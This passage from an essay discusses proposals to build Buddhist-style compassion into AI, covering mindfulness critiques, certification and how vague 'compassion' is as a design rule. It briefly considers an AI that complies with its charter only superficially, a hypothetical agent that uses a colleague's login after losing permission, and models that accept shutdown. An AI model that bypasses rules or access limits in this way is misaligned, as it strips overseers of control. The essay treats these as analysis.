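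Doctor and colleagues could reply that no living thing stays at its set point. They say that the target moves, that the environment keeps pushing the system off course, and that duḥkha is a continuous state that compels beings to act. That makes gaps very common. But a gap that will soon open is the suffering of change again, which was not the king's problem. They could also define the optimal state as awakening. Everyone short of buddhahood would then have a gap, and the definition would again cover all three kinds of duḥkha. But an engineer who adopted it would need to know what awakening is, and would have brought in the path that the definition was meant to avoid.

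The difference affects what a caring machine would do. Suppose a man spends every free hour on a video game that he enjoys and can afford. Someone who measures stress by the man's own goals will find little wrong and might improve the game. A Buddhist teacher would see craving, the cause of duḥkha according to the second noble truth, and would hope he came to want the game less. Gunther draws the same contrast, arguing that if real benefit is liberation, an assistant that responds quickly and completes tasks only shallowly approximates a helpful one, and a better one would reduce "confusion and self-grasping". Many users would object to software designed to weaken their desires, so the thinner, secular notion may well be the safer one to build in this case.

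Laukkonen and colleagues make a different substitution, in a passage they call speculative. They quote the Buddha's remark that he teaches suffering and its end, and take it to show that moral concern is rooted in how experiences feel and that positive experience is valuable in itself. In the traditional analysis, pleasant experience is also duḥkha, because it changes and depends on conditions. The two leading proposals therefore start from different accounts of suffering, and neither matches the traditional one.

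Doctor and colleagues include a glossary and acknowledge that words such as "stress" and "care" take on new meanings when biologists, Buddhists and computer scientists work together. But they also make the stronger claim that stress is a "compelling translation" of duḥkha, which holds for only part of the Buddhist term's meaning.

### The captain and the robber

A story in the *Upāyakauśalya Sūtra*, an early Mahāyāna scripture on "skill in means", shows how far a moral judgement can depend on karma and rebirth. In a past life the Buddha is a ship's captain called Great Compassion. His ship carries 500 merchants, all of them bodhisattvas, and a robber who plans to murder them for their goods. Sea gods reveal the plan to the captain in a dream. He thinks about it for seven days, then kills the robber. The robber is reborn in a heaven, and the captain's compassion shortens his own time in saṃsāra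 by a hundred thousand aeons.

The captain considers three courses, and each of them looks different to someone who doesn't believe in karma.

| The captain's choice | With karma and rebirth | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The merchants die, and the robber burns in hell for aeons | The merchants die, and the robber keeps the goods |
| Warn the merchants | They kill the robber in anger and go to hell | They can defend themselves or tie him up |
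| Kill the robber | The captain expects hell for himself and spares the robber from it | The robber dies, and the captain loses little |

In the sūtra, the killing helps the robber too. Without karma, he gains nothing by dying. Someone might still defend the captain by arguing that 500 lives outweigh one or that people may protect others from murder, but neither argument involves compassion for the robber. The case against warning the merchants also fails without karma, so the killing may no longer be necessary.

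An AI system also lacks the captain's expectation of punishment. He kills believing that he will suffer in hell for it, and the *Bodhisattvabhūmi*, in a similar case, requires the killer to accept that fate out of pity for the victim. This belief discourages anyone who might call a killing compassionate because it suits them. Nobody has proposed giving an AI system something equivalent to lose.

Restoring karma would be an odd response, though, because a machine that expected its victims to enjoy a better rebirth would be far more dangerous than one with no views on rebirth. Shōkō Asahara, whose sect Aum Shinrikyō released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, taught that killing could send victims to a higher realm. Laukkonen and colleagues say that designers should remove negative aspects of the traditions where necessary, and this belief is surely one of them. But to decide which aspects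 are negative, designers need a moral standard that they already trust. As they rely more on that standard, the age of the tradition becomes a weaker reason to trust the parts they keep.

### What modern Buddhists kept and dropped

The AI proposals inherited a selection of Buddhist teachings that others had made. David McMahan traces it to Asian reformers and Western enthusiasts of the nineteenth century in *The Making of Buddhist Modernism* (2008), which Laukkonen and colleagues cite for the term "Buddhist modernism." Christian missionaries in colonial Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, attacked Buddhism as superstition, and the reformers answered that it was more rational than Christianity. Henry Steel Olcott, an American who joined them, published a *Buddhist Catechism* in 1881. Anagarika Dharmapala told the World's Parliament of Religions in Chicago in 1893 that the Buddha's teaching agreed with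 the theory of evolution.

These reformers stressed causation, ethics, individual inquiry and, increasingly, meditation, which Burmese monks began to teach to laypeople on a large scale. They played down relics, spirits, hells and the earning of merit. They presented what was left as the Buddha's original message, which let them answer the missionaries and gave Western readers a Buddhism they could admire without converting. McMahan treats the result as a new form of Buddhism that Asians and Westerners made together, not as a fake.

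Donald Lopez is harsher. In *The Scientific Buddha* (2012), he observes that admirers have declared Buddhism compatible with science for over a century, although the science has changed enormously. They did this by leaving out whatever did not fit. He also points out that much traditional meditation was supposed to create stress, by making practitioners see the world as a prison they must escape. Śāntideva's deathbed scene is a good example, and an AI designed to reduce readers' stress would withhold the book from them.

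In a 1995 article on "the rhetoric of meditative experience", Robert Sharf argued that the modern picture of Buddhism as a set of private experiences owes much to twentieth-century teachers who were influenced by Western thought. He also argued that many monks of earlier centuries seldom meditated, and used texts about meditation for study and ritual. If Sharf is right, the "millennia of 'inner' research" that Laukkonen and colleagues appeal to involved fewer people and looked less like a programme of experiments than the phrase suggests.

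Evan Thompson, a philosopher who has long worked with Buddhists and neuroscientists, coined the phrase "Buddhist exceptionalism" in *Why I Am Not a Buddhist* (2020) for the belief that Buddhism, unlike other religions, is at heart a science of the mind. He argues that awakening is a religious ideal whose meaning depends on the tradition it belongs to, and that no brain scan could establish it as a fact. His criticism predates Contemplative AI but applies directly to one of its stated aims, developing a "physics of enlightenment" based on scientific first principles.

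These four scholars were writing about Buddhism and science in general. Their work shows that the set of Buddhist ideas now offered to AI developers is recent and selective. It does not show that these ideas fail, and a selection first made to defend Buddhism could still contain the useful parts.

### What Buddhist critics of AI object to

Joan Halifax, a Zen teacher in New Mexico, comes closest to naming a proposal. Writing in Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, she mentions the suggestion that developers build the ethos of the bodhisattva vow into AI, and the slogan "intelligence as care", which Doctor and colleagues coined. She asks whether there can be artificial compassion and answers, "Frankly, I think not". She says that redefining intelligence as care might be "too little too late". Halifax places more hope in *appamāda*, a Pāli word for vigilance about doing harm, and mainly wants the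 people who make and use AI to practise it. Her doubts concern machines and the industry's motives, and she does not argue that compassion needs a belief in rebirth.

Bhante Sujato, an Australian monk who translates early Buddhist scriptures, has posted sixteen essays on AI at SuttaCentral. According to The Digital Orientalist's *Buddhism and AI*, he objects that a machine can produce coherent sentences about the Dharma, the Buddha's teaching, without understanding it, so any meaning in them is counterfeit. His first essay, posted in April 2024, a year before Contemplative AI appeared, was about scripture translation, but the argument extends easily to a model that writes kind sentences. The Digital Orientalist's contributor, an art historian, adds that Buddhists train the body together with the mind, and that sharing a body's vulnerability with other creatures helps people care about them.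 The contributor also describes Buddharoid, a robot in a Kyoto temple that sits in a meditation pose and has a hollow oval for a head, and sees the hollow as an absence of meaning rather than śūnyatā, the Buddhist concept of emptiness.

Thupten Jinpa warns against attributing sentience to machines for a different reason. According to Scammell, he fears that such talk undermines the place of human sentience, and that people who get used to it will find it easier to dehumanise one another. His objection is to the language and its effects on people, so he could still welcome a system that treated the vulnerable well.

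In *Lessons from Buddhist ethics for AI* (Sangpo and Green, 2026), an Oxford podcast, the Tibetan monk Geshe Lodoe Sangpo argues more fully against machine compassion. He tells the host, Caroline Green, that "compassion is a way of being" and that a person can collect any amount of information and stay selfish. He thinks AI might act compassionately based on its data, but he considers it almost impossible for AI to have genuine compassion, which draws on the care a person has received and the hardships they have faced.

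Sangpo also predicts that AI might smooth everything over and relieve only immediate distress, whereas a compassionate teacher may have to act harshly for someone's long-term good. Laukkonen and colleagues want care that operates over long periods for the same reason. Here the two sides share a goal and disagree about whether engineers can achieve it, which does not depend on what the machine feels.

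Scholars who know the texts are not uniformly opposed to the proposals. Lai, in *AI Ethics and the Humanities*, warns that people may misread or misuse Buddhist scriptures without the accompanying explanations, but she welcomes the idea of intelligence as care because it reminds people that the meaning of "intelligence" is not fixed. Duckworth (2020), in *A Buddhist Contribution to Artificial Intelligence?*, sees Buddhism's role chiefly as criticism. Machines inherit the intentions and biases of the people and institutions that make them, and Buddhists have studied how hidden habits of self-centredness shape what people notice. On that view, Buddhists would do better to examine what developers want than to give them a new objective.

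### The replies, and the version that survives

Several of these points have answers. Laukkonen and colleagues state that they build on modernism, so they are not passing it off as ancient tradition. They are also familiar with the older material. Jonathan Gold, a co-author, is a scholar of Buddhism at Princeton, and Thomas Doctor, who led the 2022 paper, commented on their drafts. Some traditionally trained monks support the project too, including Geshe Thabkhe, who spoke at Dharamsala about putting compassion into every stage of AI development.

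Buddhism has also changed wherever it has gone. The bodhisattva precepts that most East Asian Buddhists take come from the *Brahma Net Sūtra*, which scholars believe was composed in China in the fifth century, and most Buddhist priests in Japan now marry. A critic who demands the authentic context therefore has to specify which one. This reply is limited because Chinese and Japanese Buddhists altered the rules but kept the goal of liberation, while the AI proposals make liberation optional. Yet the Dalai Lama does something similar when he speaks to a general audience. Scammell reports that, according to Jinpa, the Dalai Lama often describes compassion as concern for the well-being of others, "with special attention to the vulnerable", which people can accept without believing in rebirth.

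An idea can also be sound whatever its origin. Babylonian priests recorded eclipses because they read them as omens, and the cycles they found still help people who don't believe in omens to predict eclipses. A nurse who has never heard of karuṇā can be compassionate. It is therefore false that compassion means nothing outside Buddhism. The narrower claim that the machine's compassion will differ from a bodhisattva's is true, but developers can accept it. They could call their objective "care", as Doctor and colleagues mostly do, and ask to be judged on results.

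The objection still has force because Buddhist methods of making people kinder are harder to test than an eclipse table, which anyone can check against the sky. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from people who also had precepts, teachers, companions and a fear of bad rebirths, and nobody knows in advance which of these mattered. Proponents who call contemplative practice an alignment method with thousands of years of use behind it are crediting the parts they kept with the results of the whole path. Laukkonen and colleagues weaken this claim by conceding that people can misdirect contemplative insight, and that it seems to improve conduct particularly when the training includes moral reflection. They answer that engineers can build the insight into a machine's world model so that nobody has to enforce it. That may be so, but evidence from humans cannot confirm this hypothesis about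 machines.

Developers can respond to this narrower objection in two ways. They can train people, and perhaps models, with and without the missing parts and compare the results. They can also take the traditional order of training more seriously. Śāntideva's bodhisattva confesses, accepts precepts and makes a promise that is not open to revision before learning to see every goal as empty. A developer who followed that order would give a system some firm commitments before teaching it to hold its other goals lightly.

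## The objection that companies will use compassion as they used mindfulness

Companies have already adapted one Buddhist practice, mindfulness, for their own use. It is one of the eight parts of the Buddha's path, alongside others such as right speech and right livelihood. Since the late 1970s it has also become a hospital treatment and then a workplace course, and critics say that employers kept its calming effect but left out the ethics. The best-known of these critics were not writing about compassionate AI, so anyone who applies their argument to it has to show that the two cases are alike.

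### From the monastery to the office

Jon Kabat-Zinn, a molecular biologist and meditator, began teaching mindfulness to hospital patients in Worcester, Massachusetts, in 1979. His eight-week course, Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction (MBSR), was for people with pain, stress and anxiety. He left out the Buddhist ritual and most of the doctrine, so doctors could refer patients of any religion or none. He also fixed the curriculum and had his centre certify the teachers, which kept the course much the same everywhere. Schools, companies, government agencies and the US military later adopted MBSR or courses derived from it.

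Chade-Meng Tan, a Google software engineer from Singapore and a committed Buddhist, devised a meditation programme called Search Inside Yourself during the fifth of working hours that Google let staff spend on side projects. He had taught it there since 2007, according to The Economist's *The Q&A*. Tan said the programme boosted profit and contributed to world peace, Guernica's *Buddhism has found a new institutional home in the West* reports. By 2019 Google had mindfulness programmes in 64 offices, according to a post on its own blog, *Can mindfulness actually help you work smarter?* (Parcerisa, 2019). Harvard Divinity School's *Mindfulness in Silicon Valley* lists Goldman Sachs, Monsanto and the insurer Aetna among the other firms that have offered mindfulness training.

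Carolyn Chen, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what happened to meditation inside such companies for her book *Work Pray Code* (2022). Between 2013 and 2017 she interviewed just over 100 people, including engineers, executives and the teachers who served them, and visited 15 firms, according to Turner's (2022) review, *Putting California Buddhism to Work in Silicon Valley*.

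One of the people Chen met was a Zen priest whose members had stopped coming because they worked such long hours. He decided to take meditation to their offices, but he didn't want to tell anyone there that he was a priest. Another teacher said she had been told not to use the "B word". In an interview with Spiegel, in *Work, Pray, Code*, Chen says that companies also cut teachers' sessions from an hour a week to 30 minutes, then to 15, before deciding to "just give people an app". Many teachers disliked leaving out the ethical teachings, but companies had hired them to make employees more productive.

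Chen calls this process "killing the Buddha", after a ninth-century Zen master who told his students to kill the Buddha if they met him. In *Killing the Buddha*, an extract from her book, Chen (2022) explains that sellers of meditation feel they must remove its religious qualities and replace them with qualities that suit the company's goals. She declines to judge whether the result is true Buddhism.

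Her interviews also suggest that a technique can serve different purposes in different settings. Many of the older people she met had come to the area in the 1960s and 1970s in search of spiritual experience, and meditation went with joining communes and monasteries. Younger arrivals used similar practices to get more work done. Chen attributes the difference to the culture around them.

Turner, a historian of Silicon Valley, points out that she studied only its best-paid workers and that her method can't explain what drove the change. He also doubts that the change is new, since American industrialists have used religion to motivate and control workers since the Industrial Revolution. Still, her interviews are good evidence that companies chose the parts of the practice they wanted and that teachers went along against their own judgement.

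### How the criticism works

The word "McMindfulness" comes from Miles Neale, a Buddhist psychotherapist, who compared the new mindfulness programmes to food that satisfies immediately but doesn't nourish for long. Ronald Purser, a management professor, and David Loy, a Zen teacher, made the word famous in a 2013 article for the Huffington Post.

Purser and Loy base their argument in *Beyond McMindfulness* on the removal of ethics from mindfulness training. Early Buddhist texts distinguish right mindfulness from wrong mindfulness, and a sniper who concentrates perfectly on a target has the wrong kind. Right mindfulness depends on a person's intentions, conduct and way of earning a living. If trainers teach attention without these, people can use it for any purpose, including ones driven by the greed and ill will that Buddhists practise to overcome.

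Next, the company treats distress as the employee's own problem. Stress in an office may come from understaffing or an impossible deadline, but a breathing course addresses only the person who feels it. In an extract from his 2019 book *McMindfulness*, Purser complains that society has "pathologized and privatized" stress and left individuals to manage it. He objects to Kabat-Zinn's diagnosis of a "thinking disease" because it places the cause inside people's heads. Under that diagnosis, someone who has lost a job and health insurance has a duty to become more mindful.

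Purser and Loy argue that greed, ill will and delusion now drive institutions as well as individual minds. An executive can meditate every morning and never ask what the company's policies do to people. They compare corporate mindfulness courses to the "human relations" training of the 1950s and 1960s, in which managers learned to listen sympathetically to complaints but changed nothing. Critics called it "cow psychology", because contented cows give more milk. Purser adds that the Pentagon would be unlikely to pay for mindfulness if it led large numbers of soldiers to refuse to go to war.

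Chen's interviews support the first step well, but the evidence for the other two is thinner. Purser and Loy rightly note that no published study had shown that mindfulness courses make companies kinder, but they cite no study showing that the courses make staff more docile either. A nurse could learn to meditate at work and still join a union. Purser and Loy do establish that a course is unlikely to turn into criticism of the employer who buys it and can cancel it.

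### What teachers and clinicians reply

Clinicians object that the label lumps their work together with the corporate courses. Patients with chronic pain don't take MBSR to raise anyone's productivity, and Purser himself accepts that mindfulness can reduce stress and chronic anxiety. MBSR also doesn't ask people to stop thinking critically. Kabat-Zinn tells students that letting go of thoughts doesn't mean suppressing them.

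Defenders can also cite a precedent from an early discourse, in which the Buddha teaches mindfulness to King Pasenadi, who overeats. The king pays a young man to recite the instruction at every meal, and the king loses weight. Pasenadi also waged war, and nothing in the story connects the exercise to awakening. The Buddha was apparently willing to teach mindfulness for a worldly benefit to a man whose ethics were poor.

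Workplace teachers usually offer a more modest defence. Some told Chen that a short course is a way in, and that they were adapting their teaching to their students. Others have tried to put ethics and other Buddhist elements back into the training. According to Tricycle, the journal *Mindfulness* gave a special section to these "second-generation" programmes in January 2020.

Purser mocks Wisdom 2.0, the conference at which Jack Kornfield later asked Sam Altman about the bodhisattva vow, and praises activists who protested outside it over San Francisco's housing costs. He writes that their leader, a member of the Buddhist Peace Fellowship, was in effect teaching "Wisdom 101". The philosopher Amod Lele answers in Love of All Wisdom's *McMindfulness and Engaged Buddhism* (2019) that politically engaged Buddhism is just as modern as corporate mindfulness. Traditional Buddhists located the main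 problems in the mind, and many thought that trying to reform society could make things worse. Lele therefore wants critics to identify what each modern version has added to Buddhism and judge the addition on its merits, instead of asking which version is authentic.

That answers part of Purser and Loy's case, but their complaint about employers still stands because it doesn't depend on Buddhism, and a secular trade unionist could make it too. For AI, the addition to judge is a company's need for revenue.

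### Where the argument fits AI

Proponents of Contemplative AI see the history of mindfulness as encouraging. In response to the worry that they are smuggling religion into AI, Laukkonen and colleagues say that mindfulness programmes have already turned contemplative insights into secular methods with scientific support. Purser would say that this secularisation is what allowed companies to misuse mindfulness.

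The comparison with mindfulness is weakest on the removal of ethics. Mindfulness teachers could leave ethics out because they were selling attention training, whereas the AI proposals make care for others part of the objective. A company that adopted all four contemplative principles would not be repeating the mistake, but it might adopt only some of them. A business would pay for an agent that notices its own errors and doesn't cling to a bad plan, which is roughly what mindfulness and emptiness provide. Boundless care would sometimes lead the agent to refuse profitable work, so a company under pressure has a reason to leave it out or to make the agent only sound caring.

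The treatment of distress as a private matter carries over more easily. Suppose the hospital with the long waiting list buys a chatbot to comfort the people on it. The chatbot is kind and never in a hurry, so complaints fall and managers feel less pressure to hire another surgeon. A manager who counts complaints might consider this a success, but Thomas Doctor and his colleagues would not, because the patients are no closer to treatment.

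The argument is strongest where a company earns money by holding people's attention. A good friend would tell a lonely woman awake at two in the morning to get some sleep and ring her sister the next day. A company that sells advertising loses money if she follows that advice. It could give its chatbot a gentle voice, market it as compassionate and still train it to keep her talking. Purser similarly complained that mindfulness teachers treated distraction as a fault in people's minds and seldom mentioned that Google, Facebook and others make money from it.

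The argument fits better when someone other than the user pays. Employers buy mindfulness courses for their employees, and they may also buy them a wellness chatbot, while advertisers may fund a free one. The argument is much weaker when people pay for a service themselves and can judge the results. Patients will pay a doctor who gives unwelcome advice, and some customers might prefer an AI that does so.

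Companies also have more control over AI than over mindfulness. An employee who learns to meditate keeps the skill, and it may even help them decide to resign, whereas a company could retrain a model whose compassion became inconvenient. On the other hand, outsiders can run thousands of test cases on a model, which they could never do with employees who meditate.

Laukkonen and colleagues hope for a system that would promote well-being instead of short-term profit. They add that governance will have to adapt if an AI does not regard itself as the "property" of any corporation or state. Few boards of directors seem likely to fund such a system once they understand this. Purser's remark about the Pentagon also applies. The more fully an AI met the proposal's aims, the less reason a commercial developer would have to build it. A cheaper version that sounded compassionate and followed orders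 would be easier to sell.

Bill Duane, one of Thomas Doctor's co-authors on the 2022 paper, has worked on both corporate mindfulness and compassionate AI. He used to run well-being programmes at Google. According to Mindful's *Bill Duane*, he was senior manager in charge of "Well Being and Sustainable High Performance Learning" and brought mindfulness practices to the company. He later became strategy and implementation lead at Doctor's institute, the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's podcast page *Is the Future of AI Buddhist?* (2021). He still speaks about compassion in AI, for example in The Human Recovery Lab's *Programming Compassion Into AI, "Bodhi Chitta," & Surviving Tech* (2026).

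This proves a connection between corporate mindfulness and the AI proposals, but not that anyone did anything wrong. Duane described the concentration and performance practices at Google as very successful, and said he intended to make the compassion and ethics practices equally successful. Purser would recognise that order, with performance first and compassion later, but it also shows that Duane saw the gap and wanted to fill it. Mindful also reports his belief in a "chain of goodness", in which looking after individuals leads to a better business and then to a better world. Purser and Loy deny that the second step follows from the first, since a business may pursue something that harms the world however well its staff feel.

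### Hershock's objection to effortless lives

A company that sincerely wanted to build compassionate AI would escape most of these criticisms, but not Peter Hershock's. Hershock, one of the Buddhism & AI Initiative's leaders, distinguishes problems from predicaments. A problem has a solution that people can define in advance. For example, hybrid and electric cars reduce emissions from driving. A predicament arises when people's own aims conflict. They may want both a stable climate and cheap flights, and no engineer can resolve that conflict for them. They have to decide what matters more and then change how they live.

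Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, applies this to alignment, which researchers treat as the technical problem of making AI do what designers and users want. Hershock thinks that people would still have conflicting values even if researchers fully solved this problem, and that AI would amplify the conflicts by serving all of those values more effectively. A parent may want a child to read more but also want a quiet hour, and a tablet that learns from the household's behaviour will probably provide the quiet hour.

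The Buddhism & AI Initiative's *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, which draws on Hershock's work, makes a related distinction between tools and technologies. People can put down a tool, but few can opt out of a technology, which includes the industries, laws and habits around the tool. The essay compares AI to guns. The slogan that people do the killing directs attention to whoever pulled the trigger and away from what widespread gun ownership does to a society. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's good manners are a feature of the tool and don't show what happens to a society in which most people confide in chatbots.

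Hershock's deeper worry is about desire. In *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game* (2020), he argues that people who get better at getting what they want must also get better at wanting, which requires a constant sense that something is missing. Recommendation systems speed up this spiral without coercion. They learn what holds a person's attention and supply more of it, which strengthens the craving behind duḥkha. Hershock calls the likely result a "heavenly" life, free of the need to learn from mistakes. The word is a criticism, because in traditional Buddhist cosmology the gods live so pleasantly that they rarely bother to practise.

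The bodhisattva's training takes work. It consists of six perfections: generosity, moral clarity, patience, valiant effort (vīrya), attentive poise and wisdom. No one can practise them for someone else. Hershock considers attention the most urgent today, because people who can't direct their own attention can't examine or change their intentions. If he is right, a machine that relieved every difficulty as soon as it appeared would take away people's chances to become patient or wise, and a system with boundless care might do this more thoroughly than an indifferent one.

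Proponents could answer that they already want care that allows some distress for a later good, but the machine would then have to judge which difficulties are good for a person. Hershock has to make a similar distinction. He welcomes AI that could help end hunger and give everyone health care, so he doesn't think all hardship is instructive. He wants technology to support intelligent human practices rather than replace them, yet people have handed over arithmetic and map-reading without obvious moral loss. His argument is most convincing for activities such as raising children or comforting a friend, where the effort is a large part of what one person gives another.

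### Who could certify compassion?

Laukkonen and colleagues warn that companies may call an AI "mindful" or "compassionate" merely for branding, a practice known as "carewashing". Purser describes how the fast-food chain KFC used meditation to promote chicken pot pies, with a video showing Colonel Sanders in the lotus posture with a pie for a head. To prevent carewashing in AI, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest independent oversight similar to organic certification in farming, with help from experts in contemplative practice, but they do not name a certifier or a test.

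An organic inspector checks how a farmer grew an apple, such as which pesticides were used, and doesn't need to judge whether the apple is good. Governments write the rules and approve the inspectors. No such agreed rules exist for compassion, and a Theravāda monk, a Zen priest and a secular meditation teacher might each write different ones. AI auditors know how to test a model but have no special knowledge of compassion. A panel could include both kinds of expert, but someone would still have to pay for it, and if a company chose and paid its own certifier, the certification would be another kind of branding.

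Mindfulness also had certification, but it didn't prevent the abuses critics describe. Kabat-Zinn's centre certified MBSR teachers, and Purser compares this to McDonald's training its franchise owners at "Hamburger University" so that the food would taste the same everywhere. The certificates helped keep the course consistent but did not cover what an employer hoped to gain by offering it.

Laukkonen and colleagues propose some measurements for AI that a certifier might use. Researchers could set tasks that show whether a system detects its own hidden biases and subgoals and adapts to contradictory information without becoming fixated. They could also simulate agents with the contemplative principles, then check whether such an agent is a better model of the AI's behaviour than one with shallower beliefs. The tasks would test self-monitoring and flexibility more directly than care, and neither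 method would examine the company.

A certifier who took Purser and Loy seriously would look for cases where acting in the user's interest would cost the company money. Inspectors could pose as a user who wants to cancel a subscription, or one who has been talking to the chatbot for six hours and mentions a neglected friend, and record whether the chatbot helps the user leave. They could ask for the targets the company set during training and find out whether managers earn bonuses for the time people spend on the product. They would have to repeat these checks after each update, because a company can change a model overnight. Passing would show only that the company had not put its revenue ahead of its users in the cases the inspectors tried. That is a lower standard than compassion, but inspectors could check it without agreeing on what compassion is.

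## The objection that compassion is too vague to build from

Critics who find compassion too vague to build from think the word leaves open too many decisions about how a system should act. An engineer who has promised to build a compassionate system has to define compassion, because the system must eventually choose between actions, whereas an inspector can avoid defining it by checking something narrower.

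A test makes the complaint more exact. A principle guides design only if it rules out some designs that a competent builder would otherwise consider. For example, requiring a bridge to carry a forty-tonne lorry rules out some of an engineer's possible designs, while requiring it to serve the community rules out none. The test specifies a competent builder because almost any principle rules out something. "Don't build a chatbot that torments the bereaved" is sound advice, but it fails the test because no competent builder would consider building one.

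Compassion passes this test in some cases, so the word isn't empty. For example, it counts against a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking so that its maker can sell advertising, a design that a competent builder would consider. Its vagueness becomes a problem when every proposed design is well meant and the builders disagree about which is kindest.

Proponents concede part of this objection. Sullberg wants to engineer compassion but doubts that anyone can specify it completely. The fullest version of the objection comes from the wider field of AI ethics.

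### Why principles work better in medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, published *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* in 2019. By then at least 84 public and private initiatives had issued ethical principles for AI. Reviewers who compared them found that they were converging on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect for the patient's choices, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt thought it was too early to celebrate this convergence, which many people saw as progress.

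He argued that doctors rely on more than the wording of a principle like "do good" when they choose a treatment. They share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty. Their profession has a long history of settled cases and tested ways of turning principles into decisions. Licensing boards and courts can punish them for serious mistakes. AI developers had very little of this. They worked for companies with different aims, had no comparable tradition, and seldom faced a penalty for ignoring a principle they had signed. Two firms could therefore endorse "fairness" but mean incompatible things by it, and the disagreement would become clear only when someone had to write the software.

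Mittelstadt was writing about AI ethics in general, three years before Doctor and colleagues proposed the bodhisattva vow as a design principle. His argument applies fairly well to compassion, because Buddhists also supported their principle with arrangements similar to the doctors', including Asaṅga's list of offences and the duty to confess them. A student unsure what compassion required could ask a teacher who knew the student. The AI proposals omit most of this, so builders have to supply the cases and accountability themselves.

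### One request and three compassionate answers

Suppose a man whose mother died six weeks ago gives a chatbot her letters and voice messages and asks it to speak as her every evening. Companies already sell chatbots that imitate the dead, so builders have to expect requests like this.

Suppose also that the builder has adopted the wisdom charter that Laukkonen and colleagues recommend. One version of its clause on care reads "Regard others' suffering as your own misalignment signal", and the clause on non-duality reads "No fundamental separation between agent and other". Three conscientious builders could apply these clauses to the man's request and build three different chatbots.

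| What the chatbot does | How its builder reads the clause on suffering | How its builder reads the clause on separation |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks as the mother every evening | The man can't sleep, and hearing her turns of phrase helps, so saying yes corrects the error | A system with no fixed self to protect gives up nothing by speaking as someone else |
| Refuses | Each conversation will make the next one harder to miss, and he will suffer more in the end | He is clinging to his mother as a separate and permanent person, and the chatbot shouldn't help him do it |
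| Agrees for a few weeks and urges him to see his family | Some comfort now is worth a small risk later | His sister and friends belong to the same whole as he does, and he needs them |

The remaining clauses don't help choose between the three chatbots. For mindfulness, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest a routine called "Pause-Check-Correct-Proceed", which all three could carry out before giving their different answers. For emptiness, they suggest clauses saying that no single view or goal has absolute status, which counts equally against always agreeing and always refusing. The charter's classifier would check whether an answer sufficiently considers the well-being of everyone it affects, but the builders disagree about what is sufficient.

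Builders who look to Buddhist literature for a precedent could draw different lessons from the same story. Kisā Gotamī carried her dead son from house to house, asking for medicine. The Buddha told her he could help if she brought him a mustard seed from a household where nobody had ever died. She went from door to door, found no such household, and understood that death comes to everyone. One builder could point out that the Buddha went along with her request, another that he meant to end her illusion that her son could be cured, and a third that he did both within a day.

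The builders disagree partly about facts, such as whether daily conversations with an imitation shorten grief or prolong it. Researchers can study that question, and builders would need the results to apply even the most precise principle, so it would be unfair to blame the charter for this part of the disagreement. But if the builders agreed on every fact, they would still have decisions to make.

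One question is how long a period to count. Suppose the conversations lower the man's distress by two points on a ten-point scale for three months, then raise it by one point for the following nine because he has stopped seeing his friends. A builder who counts only the first three months finds six point-months of relief and agrees, while one who counts the whole year finds a net three point-months of harm and refuses. Laukkonen and colleagues want care to operate over both short and long periods, but they don't specify how much a bad month later should count against a good one now. Similarly, their equation for care includes a weight for other people's distress but doesn't give it a value.

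The builders also have to decide whose suffering matters. The man's sister may hate the idea of a machine making up words for their mother. Many Tibetan Buddhists would include the mother too, because they believe that the dead pass through an intermediate state in which their relatives' grief can trouble them. A clause that covers all beings leaves the builders to decide what to do when those beings want different things.

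The clause on suffering also doesn't mention choice. The man is an adult who knows he would be talking to a machine, and he may prefer to hear his mother's voice even if it makes him sadder. Nobody stops a widower from visiting a grave every day. A builder who gives a lot of weight to people's choices will agree to the request even while expecting some harm, but one who thinks only about suffering will refuse.

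Sullberg's three requirements do better than the clauses, at least in part. The requirement of recognition rules out a chatbot that a competent builder might well have designed, one that answers the man's first message with an immediate yes or no, because it wouldn't have found out what he needs. Equanimity is less useful here, because it allows the chatbot to leave some grief unrelieved but a builder still has to decide when it should. Non-exclusion lengthens the list of possible sufferers.

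The same openness makes a charter hard to audit. Laukkonen and colleagues worry that an AI might comply with the charter superficially and bypass its intent, and they recommend vigilant auditing and regular updates to prevent this. An auditor who examined the three chatbots would find that each follows the charter in good faith. To catch a fourth that was only pretending to follow it, the auditor would need to know what the charter's authors intended in a case like this, which they haven't specified.

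### A document that ranks duties

In September 2026, Microsoft published Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft open to public consultation, for the models the company builds itself. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). It is 37 pages long, and Microsoft intends it to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

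Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI puts human control before capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), an article in the education-technology magazine THE Journal. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Models also may not hide their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026).

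Microsoft's ranking passes the test easily. Suppose an agent that books operations for a hospital loses its permission to edit the surgeon's calendar late on a Friday, but could finish the job by using a colleague's login. Customers like agents that get things done, so a competent builder would consider allowing this. Microsoft's ranking rules it out, even though a patient will then wait until Monday for an operation date. Under the charter, the patient's worry and the trouble the colleague might get into are both misalignment signals, and the builder has to find some way of comparing them.

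A ranking also has limits, because it settles conflicts only between the things it ranks. The grieving man can switch off any of the three chatbots, so putting human control first doesn't determine which is best. Someone would have to rank comfort, honesty and independence too, and any order they chose would probably give a bad answer for some families. Proponents of compassion would say this is why they prefer a principle that can be applied differently in each case. Microsoft accepts some bad answers, such as the patient's lost weekend, in exchange for knowing in advance what its models will do.

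Laukkonen and colleagues couldn't simply add a ranking like Microsoft's, because under their clauses on emptiness no view or goal is absolute. They could add a provisional ranking. But people rank duties mainly for hard cases, and a model that may set the ranking aside when the context seems to require it is most likely to do so in those cases.

### When the reader is a language model

So far the builders have had to work out what each clause requires. Under the constitutional method the model does this instead, and it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing about grief, kindness and harm. A phrase that would be useless in a computer program might therefore be enough to guide it.

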